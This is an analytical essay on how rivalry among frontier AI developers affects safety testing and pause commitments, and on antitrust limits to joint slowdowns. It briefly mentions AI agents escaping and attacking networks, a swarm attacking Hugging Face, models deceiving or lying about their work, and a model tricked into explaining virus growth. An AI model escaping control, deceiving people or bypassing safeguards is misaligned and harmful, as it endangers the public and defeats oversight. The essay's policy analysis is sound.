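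A company can also relax its rules when a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirmed the change in risk and publicly acknowledged the adjustment. Anthropic has made its promises depend even more on what rivals do.

### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

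GovAI explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with narrower ones, which are still in the July version of the policy.

If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay as long as necessary to make that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument and that Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

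Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic and a competitor that barely monitors its agents are both two months from such a model. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer thinks Anthropic's model is unsafe, she can still refuse to approve it, but she can't point to a public promise that the company will wait. She would also face the most pressure to approve it in this situation.

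Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice leads to a bad result for everyone. It argued that the danger from AI depends on all developers, so if a careful one stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The Edge Singapore reported that the company said it needed the change to remain competitive.

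The argument is more convincing for some dangers than for others. If a rival already sells a model that helps people build biological weapons, holding back a second one may prevent little harm. But if Anthropic's own agents might escape and attack someone's network, training or releasing them adds to the danger even if a rival's model is already unsafe.

Another difficulty is that every developer can reason in the same way. If all of them promise to wait only when they are clearly ahead, nobody has to wait in a close race. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in thezvi, objects to the broader strategy of staying at the frontier to set an example. It argues that influencing others doesn't justify racing for first, since Anthropic's chief executive,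 Dario Amodei, accepts that a company could set an example from second place. It also argues that Anthropic's standards are far too low to make up for speeding up the race.

After questions from readers, Anthropic added in April that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but it did not promise to pause. It called the addition a clarification.

In November, Anthropic unilaterally delayed pretraining by six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will wait beyond January if its security and safety measures aren't good enough by then. The company also held back general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4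 models since mid-October.

So a developer can slow down in a close race without an agreement or a legal order. This is some evidence that the February change wasn't needed, although six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause the old promise could have required.

### Two models of an AI race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race in which several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose 0.3, disaster follows 70% of the time.

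A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%.

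Information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If both teams in a two-team race know who is ahead and by how much, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it by taking no precautions. If enmity were 0.5, the follower would mind losing less, so the leader could choose 0.4. The average gap between two random capabilities is one third, so at an enmity of 1 the average chance of disaster is about 67%, compared with 50% when neither team knows anything about capabilities.

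This is uncomfortably close to a policy of delaying only when a developer has a significant lead. But in the model, there is one winner, teams choose their precautions only once, and all safety work slows them down. In practice, developers sell competing AI systems for years, and some safety work makes a system more useful.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, assumes that customers, liability and regulation give companies some reason to develop AI responsibly, but perhaps not enough, because much of the harm falls on other people. Competition can then lead companies to spend less on safety than they would if they could rely on one another. The argument is conceptual, and it neither assumes a single winner nor gives an equation for the chance of disaster. The paper concludes that companies are more likely to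 cooperate if they trust one another, gain more from cooperating, gain less from cheating, lose less when a rival cheats, and would all be worse off if everyone cheated.

Askell and her co-authors therefore wanted companies to open more of their work to outside oversight, so that each could see whether the others were keeping their promises. This is consistent with the earlier result because the two papers concern different information. A developer that learns its rival is only a month behind may cut its tests short. If it learns that the rival is running full tests, it can run its own with less risk of falling behind.

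thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, asked others to do the same, and suggested using the figure to measure the pace of progress. Those figures would mostly show how capable each company's models were. Publishing them could make the race between the companies worse unless they also agreed what to do if progress was too fast.

### Two firms, then three

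A simple invented example shows how rivalry affects a strict safety officer. Developers A and B each have a new model and must decide whether to test it fully or skip some tests. The numbers represent whatever the companies want, such as profit, with A's result first.

| | B tests fully | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips tests | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Developer A does better by skipping testing, whatever developer B does. A gets 4 rather than 3 if B tests, and 2 rather than 1 if B skips. The same is true for B, so both skip and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each would get if both tested.

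Now suppose that A appoints an officer who blocks every release until the tests are complete. B still skips its tests, so A's payoff falls from 2 to 1 and B gets 4. The officer has made A's model safer and done exactly what A asked, but the lower payoff gives A's directors a reason to replace her with someone who will allow releases before testing is finished.

A penalty for skipping changes this. If the penalty is 1.5, a company that skips gets 2.5 when its rival tests and 0.5 when its rival skips. Testing gives it 3 and 1 in the same cases, so both companies test, neither pays the penalty, and the officer at A now saves her company money. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, because a company gains only 1 by skipping.

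The companies also have to expect to pay the penalty. If inspectors catch only half of the skipped tests, the penalty has to be more than 2. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would do little to deter a company that expected to gain $200 million from an early release, as in the earlier illustration.

Then a third developer, C, enters the market and stays out of the agreement. In the two-firm table, a company that skips gains 1 and its rival loses 2. Suppose that with three firms, each of the two rivals loses 2.

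| Who skips | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only C | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A and C | 2 | -1 | 2 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B keep testing because of the penalty and get 1 each, while C skips testing and gets 4. A and B are still better off than if everyone skipped, which would give each developer 0. But if A can leave the agreement, it can skip testing without penalty and get 2. B would then get -1, so it would leave too, and all three would get 0. A voluntary standards authority without Meta could face this problem even if its members had agreed to heavy fines.

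A law that applied the penalty to C would solve the problem. If the companies can see one another's tests and will face the same choice again, A and B could instead threaten to skip testing whenever C does. C would then expect 0 from skipping and 3 from testing, so the threat might work. But if it failed, A and B would have to carry it out by releasing poorly tested models. The public would bear the extra risk, which none of these numbers include.

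### Proposals to slow down together

In a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of several developers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The AI Daily Brief counted more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

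Signatories who help set the pace at rival companies wanted a way to control it, though they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They may be in the same position as A and B, who would both rather test but can't rely on each other to do so.

Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed first placing embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, then setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies would continue training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders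 confirm it.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he didn't explain his forecast that a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. That criticism is fair, but the case for having time to study a new model depends much less on the exact date.

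*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked for an exemption from competition law so that rival developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported versions of his plan within hours. However, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

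Amodei's November essay relied more on law. Mynavi News reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, with a public agency able to extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it may still use the model for safety and security work. A legal waiting period would give a safety officer a fixed time to study the model, and the head of research couldn't shorten it by pointing to a rival.

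Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a different trigger in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. For example, if one company's agents could reliably break into hospital networks, its rivals would also stop developing that ability until they knew how to control it.

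Alaga and Schuett described four ways developers could pause. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, hire the same auditor and all pause whenever any model failed the auditor's tests, or be legally required to pause. The agreement and the shared auditor raise difficult questions of competition law. In the three-firm example, only a legal duty would reliably bind firm C.

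The scheme would make it easier for testers to report problems, since doing so would no longer put their company behind its rivals. But it could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because one bad result would stop work across the industry. A developer that was behind might welcome a false alarm. The shared auditor seems the best protection against both risks, as it could choose the tests and repeat any suspicious result.

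Some developers might accept a mutual slowdown. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as saying it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

### How rivalry can reward safety

All of this assumes that skipping tests is profitable, which depends on how customers, courts and employees respond. If a company that skips tests loses enough customers or has to pay enough compensation, the market already imposes the penalty above 1. Then a strict officer improves her company's results, and competition gives rivals a reason to copy her.

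Amodei, quoted by thezvi, says Anthropic asks new employees who chose it for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. thezvi warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. Amodei also has an interest in telling this story, but Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators suggests that something like this does happen. Anthropic's policy also says that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

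Liability can help with harms that customers don't notice. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for damage caused by their carelessness even if they have followed all the AI rules. Such liability gives a company a reason to run tests that no regulator requires, though it is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company.

Competing developers may also find one another's mistakes. If two developers test for deception in different ways and get opposite results on similar models, both have a reason to check their methods. If they used the same test, both might pass and learn nothing. Rivals also have a motive to publicize failures that the company responsible would rather not discuss.

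These rewards work best when outsiders can see the difference. Customers would notice an assistant that lied about its work, but they can't easily tell whether a developer spent two days or two months testing a model before its own staff used it. Competition is therefore likely to improve the safety of products more than the safety of training and internal use, where several of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

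### The cartel charge and smaller developers

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, attacked Amodei's plan the day after it appeared. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but called it "a cartel by any other name" for a few dominant companies to write them while also deciding how fast the technology should advance.

Gomez cited the Securities and Exchange Commission, which in 1975 approved three credit rating agencies for use in its capital rules without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to bad mortgage securities. He also cited European car manufacturers, which won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

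These examples show how a safety argument can protect established companies, but they don't show that the argument is false. Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises and earned the lowest score in Stelling and colleagues' study of safety frameworks. He told an investment summit that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

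Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also described what the big companies want as cartel-like, according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive suggested slowing down.

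Il Foglio makes the clearest economic argument. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators voluntarily and asked governments to impose them on its competitors. A company that already pays for evaluators gains an advantage if the law makes its competitors pay for them too, because a large developer can spread the cost over billions of dollars in sales, while a small one may have to give up a product. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that a company that helps to set a safety threshold also influences when its rivals can release their models.

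Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and that the effect of regulation depends on what it requires (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's policy asks regulators to try to avoid creating unnecessary work for smaller developers. Limits on the most capable models would also slow Anthropic, at least at first, and give companies behind it a chance to catch up. This is a reasonable argument for the limits, but a weaker argument for letting the leading companies design them.

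Revenue thresholds may protect small companies less than they appear to. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue spares them extra compliance work. For instance, a large customer might ask all its suppliers to meet the standard that the law imposes only on the biggest companies.

Rivalry poses a more direct problem for developers that publish their models' weights. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their weights private. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares strict safety rules to approval procedures that drug companies might design to keep cheaper generics off the market.

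An open model can be more dangerous than a hosted one with the same abilities. If someone gets past a hosted model's safeguards, its developer can repair them for everyone. An open model's developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards themselves. A rule that sets the same limit on the risk left after safeguards will therefore sometimes allow a hosted model and block an equally capable open one.

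Such a rule would still benefit the companies that sell hosted models, so they shouldn't decide where it applies. A public agency could publish the test and its reasons, let small and open-weight developers challenge them, and require the same evidence of danger whether the model came from Anthropic or a start-up. It could also pay for small developers' tests, so that they wouldn't have to keep a safe model off the market because they couldn't afford to prove it was safe.

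## What competition law allows developers to do together

A developer that holds its model back for six extra weeks of testing does not break competition law. If it promises a rival that it will wait if the rival does too, both companies may be breaking the law, even if both models badly need the tests. Most joint safety work falls between these two cases, and developers, officials and some customers disagree about how much of it is legal.

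### The American and European rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. Anyone who sues must also prove that the companies had an agreement. Two developers that delay their models because they read the same alarming paper haven't agreed on anything. But a jury can infer an unwritten agreement from a conversation followed by behaviour that makes sense only if each company was relying on the other.

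Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Proof that the competitors made such an agreement is enough for them to lose, and they can't defend themselves by showing that their prices were fair. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason".

Suppose three developers set up a joint testing laboratory and agree to test nowhere else. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff would have to show that the agreement harms competition, perhaps by delaying new models. The developers could answer that the laboratory makes their products better. They could still lose if the plaintiff showed that a looser arrangement, such as letting members also test elsewhere, would have worked as well.

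Plaintiffs seldom win under the rule of reason, so the court's choice of test often decides the case. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst offenders, and their executives can face up to ten years in prison. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss.

The European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements and looser "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". An agreement is exempt if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. The European Commission can fine companies that break the rule up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

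### Safety as a defence

The leading American case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead engineers to do inferior work and so endanger the public. The Court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", so an industry that thinks it needs less competition than others has to make that case to Congress.

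The engineers' argument closely resembles the case for a coordinated slowdown, which is that competition makes AI developers careless, so they should delay training or release together. Developers could reply that they would still compete on price and quality, but the engineers also kept competing in other ways.

Safety can count in a company's favour when it improves competition. For example, a shared test of how often models invent facts would help a hospital choose between two products. It is much harder for a company to rely on a lower risk of a pandemic, because most of the people protected aren't its customers, and an American court might have to disregard most of the harm to them.

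European law has a little more room for such benefits. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors accept benefits to society in general, such as cleaner air, if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the customers the agreement harms. Almost everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, including AI developers' customers. The companies would still have to prove the benefit and show that no less restrictive agreement would achieve it, which would be difficult when nobody can estimate the risk with much confidence.

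### From shared warnings to a shared slowdown

Sharing vulnerabilities is legally the safest form of cooperation. The tester in the earlier example, who tricked a model into explaining how to grow a virus, can tell her counterparts at other companies about the trick and the repair without giving them any reason to compete less. She should not tell them that the repair will delay her company's next launch.

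Reporting incidents is nearly as safe, but incident reports contain more commercial detail. A full account of an escaped agent might reveal what the company was training, on how much hardware and for which customer. A reporting centre can remove such details before passing the warning on. It should also include small developers, since warning only the three largest would give those three an advantage.

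Joint testing can usually be justified under the rule of reason because it can give each company better tests than it could afford alone. The danger is that the companies may learn too much about one another. If a shared laboratory shows every member all the scores, for example, one company could learn that its closest rival is four months behind. It would be better for the laboratory to give each developer only its own results and publish only what customers need.

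Common standards are riskier because they affect what companies build. Under the Commission's guidelines, a standard is normally acceptable if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it and everybody can use it on fair terms. A shared definition of "reliably" for attacks on hospital networks could meet these conditions. A standard would be harder to defend if it required a type of monitoring that only its authors could afford, or if it stopped members from competing on safety by forbidding them to exceed its requirements.

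Certification becomes dangerous when buyers require it and competitors control who gets it. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a private fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting against a proposal to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel maker from antitrust liability, although governments routinely adopted the code as law. The steel companies had also raised safety objections, some of which may have been sincere. An AI authority that denied a certificate to an open-weight model would need a published test, evidence that the model had failed it, and an appeal to someone who didn't work for a competitor.

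Exchanging release plans has more to do with ordinary rivalry than with safety. If two companies are preparing to launch in January and one learns privately that the other has slipped to March, it can take its time or raise its prices, even though neither has promised anything. European authorities often treat private exchanges about future plans as restrictions of competition in themselves. Such exchanges may also make the race more dangerous, as in Armstrong and his colleagues' model.

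A coordinated slowdown is the riskiest step. If developers agree that none of them will release a more capable model before June, they limit both output and innovation, and a court could well condemn the agreement outright. They could argue that courts reserve outright condemnation for familiar kinds of cartel and that nobody has tried this kind of agreement before. A short pause while several companies repair the same flaw together would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than an open-ended limit on the pace of progress, because the pause might be a necessary part of the joint repair.

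In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to the carmakers standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. AI developers who agreed to hold back a technology could fairly say that they were protecting the public more, whereas the carmakers had agreed to protect it less. But the developers would still have to justify limiting technical development, and a sincere motive alone would not be enough.

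Companies can't avoid the problem by having someone else coordinate them. Under Alaga and Schuett's shared-auditor scheme, for example, if each developer agrees to pause because the others have, the auditor may be the channel for an agreement between them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a comparable case in which a federal appeals court revived claims against companies that used the same pricing software. The claims emphasised the software's use of private data and its common recommendations.

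### Hua and Belfield's analysis

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined many of these questions, mainly under EU law, in *AI & Antitrust*, a 2021 article in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology. They reviewed proposals for responsible AI development, including outside audits and closer cooperation on safety research. They found tensions with competition law but thought companies could reduce many of them by designing their cooperation carefully and talking to the authorities early.

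In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A promise by one company isn't an agreement, but if the other project accepted the offer, a leading competitor would stop competing and lend its staff to the leader. Customers would lose a choice, and the leader might become so dominant that its other conduct also came under suspicion.

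The article's main practical lesson still holds. Calling a project "safety cooperation" does little to show that it is lawful, so lawyers have to look at what each company will learn, what it gives up and who can't join. But since 2021, large numbers of people have started paying for these models every month, so identifiable customers can now claim that a delay cost them money.

### Ways to get legal certainty

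An article in Just Security argues that doubt about the law is enough to prevent useful cooperation. Its example is adversarial distillation, in which somebody uses another company's model at scale and trains a cheaper copy on the answers. American developers had a common interest in stopping this but no coordinated response, which the article attributes to antitrust fears. Fear of revealing secrets to a rival may also explain some of their reluctance. Still, a company lawyer who knows that losing an antitrust case means paying triple damages has an easy reason to tell the head of safety not to call a rival.

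The Justice Department and the FTC addressed a similar fear in an April 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity. They said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's legal analysis of the AI debate, the statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans. It is therefore a good model for sharing the virus trick, but it offers no clear guidance on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

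The following year Congress went further by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call reports that political objections have held up a long-term renewal, although a draft AI bill would extend the law through fiscal 2035. A developer relying on the law would have to check that it was still in force and that the information counted as a cyber threat. A way to make a chatbot explain virology, for example, might not count.

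Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026 with an "open invitation". On 5 August, it withdrew a letter it had sent in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). The letter had value for the 39 years it lasted, but an AI developer would want to know whether its own would survive the next change of policy. Just Security adds that these letters, and the FTC's similar advisory opinions, often take months. That is acceptable for setting up a new testing laboratory but too slow for responding to an escaped agent.

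Other American laws offer more protection in return for more oversight. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit any damages to the actual loss and ensure that courts apply the rule of reason. A standards organisation can get the same treatment if it is open and balances the interests involved, but the companies that take part in it are not protected. The authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would need a wider membership to have a strong claim to even this limited protection.

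The Defense Production Act allows the government to set up voluntary agreements between companies. The Attorney General must find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose, and companies that stay within the agreement have a defence in court. The government used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. This approach would suit an urgent and well-defined danger if the President could connect the danger to national defence, which the Act defines broadly.

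| Route | What it gives the companies | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement | Reassurance about technical cyber information | Doesn't settle questions about pace or release dates |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present view of one plan | The department can withdraw it; others can still sue |
| New AI guidance | A general account of what officials would challenge | Courts may find it persuasive but needn't follow it |
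| Notified research venture | Rule of reason and no triple damages | The companies can still lose |
| Government-led agreement | A defence for conduct within the agreement | Needs a national defence purpose and close supervision |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever protection Congress writes | Companies may have to prove that they qualify |

Mondaq stresses that guidance is not the same as an exemption. It cites the FTC's January 2025 statement on workers who organise, which interpreted an exemption that Congress had already created. An agency can't create a new exemption by itself, so even if the Justice Department announced that a six-month slowdown was acceptable, a customer could still sue over it.

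### The proposed exemption

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation from antitrust law. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) described it as a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating defences, mainly against Chinese attempts to steal American technology. Its House sponsors also emphasise protecting hospitals, water systems and the electric grid, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

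The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), as Schiff's office published it, also covers a "coordinated delay or limitation" of AI development, use, training or testing. Before starting, companies must give the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and of the restriction they plan. They must use what they learn only for security and have internal controls to prevent other uses. A company that is sued must prove that it qualifies.

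A summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff lists price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that would stay illegal. According to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the government would also keep the companies' notices from the public, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the AI risks worse. Confidentiality makes sense when a notice describes an unfixed flaw, but it would also prevent a small developer from learning that its largest competitors had agreed to a delay until the delay had begun.

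What the bill allows depends largely on how broadly officials and courts read the risks it covers. Two companies that both find their models leaking instructions for a weapon could use it to pause together for three weeks, which seems sensible, but companies that fear their models are generally becoming too powerful might try to use it to pause for a year. Google apparently hopes for a fairly broad reading, since its endorsement, which Capitol Releases reproduces, refers to collaborating on standards and benchmarks as well as sharing intelligence.

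The bill requires companies to give notice but not to get permission. If the Antitrust Division did nothing, the companies could go ahead and defend themselves later. An earlier version by Representative Bob Latta, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, would have sent the notice to the FTC as well as the Attorney General. That would have been useful, because one agency might notice a problem the other missed.

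In early December, it was unclear whether the exemption would become law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a Bloomberg report that the exemption bill had been added to the defence legislation. Congressional leaders had not yet published the final package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, and neither earlier report establishes that the package includes the exemption.

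### The argument over whether developers need one

The companies took different positions. In September, Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Three days after his essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, and compared them to cooperation between airlines. In October, Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

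Amodei and Lehane could both be right, since a conversation about test methods and an agreement to limit development carry very different legal risks. But the first can lead to the second, for example if engineers who meet to compare signs of deception in their models start discussing whether either company should launch in March.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption. He thought the companies were asking for both regulation and an exemption, and that the combination would protect them from new competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among some lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Ferguson's worry is reasonable, but it applies much more to joint limits on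 releases than to a warning about a flaw, which helps a new competitor as long as it receives the warning too.

The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who was then running its Antitrust Division, also thought existing law was sufficient, but said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". He referred to the 2014 statement, and the department was reportedly considering updated guidance. The companies may want something more lasting than his assurance, because Trump had already nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division.

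Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan, who both enforced antitrust law in the Biden administration, thought existing law was sufficient without an exemption. Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. He is probably right that the law allows most technical cooperation. His second claim is less convincing when developers are in a close race, because one that tests its products may lose customers to one that doesn't.

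European officials have been cautious too. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* sums up their view in its headline. An American official at the same time wanted to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them. Competition can reduce some risks, for example by preventing the whole economy from depending on one flawed model. But it can also lead developers to test every model for less time, so the claim that it mitigates risk needs more support than a general preference for competition.

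The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) anonymously quotes a group of antitrust experts who were asked the question in November. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, including quick replies to requests for business review letters. One expert thought a standards organisation could work within existing law. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance because developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

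One expert objected to the suggestion that agencies could accept less competition in exchange for more safety. The *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids this, and officials who allowed it for AI might soon have to allow it for other popular causes. Competition officials are also poorly placed to judge how much a month's delay would improve safety.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests, because several existing legal routes give different degrees of protection. This seems right for sharing information about flaws, incidents and test methods, where a page of clear guidance would probably help more than a new statute. But companies that coordinated a slowdown would need protection from Congress, because guidance can't stop private lawsuits.

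The AI guidance that the Justice Department published on 3 December covers how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). It emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what systems may do without human approval. A developer could use the guidance to strengthen its own compliance function, but not to find out what agreements it may make with a rival.

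### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in northern California. They filed on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026), six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

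The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They object to rivals making this decision together, not to any company slowing down by itself. Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals within hours. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the plan to the July letter in which employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

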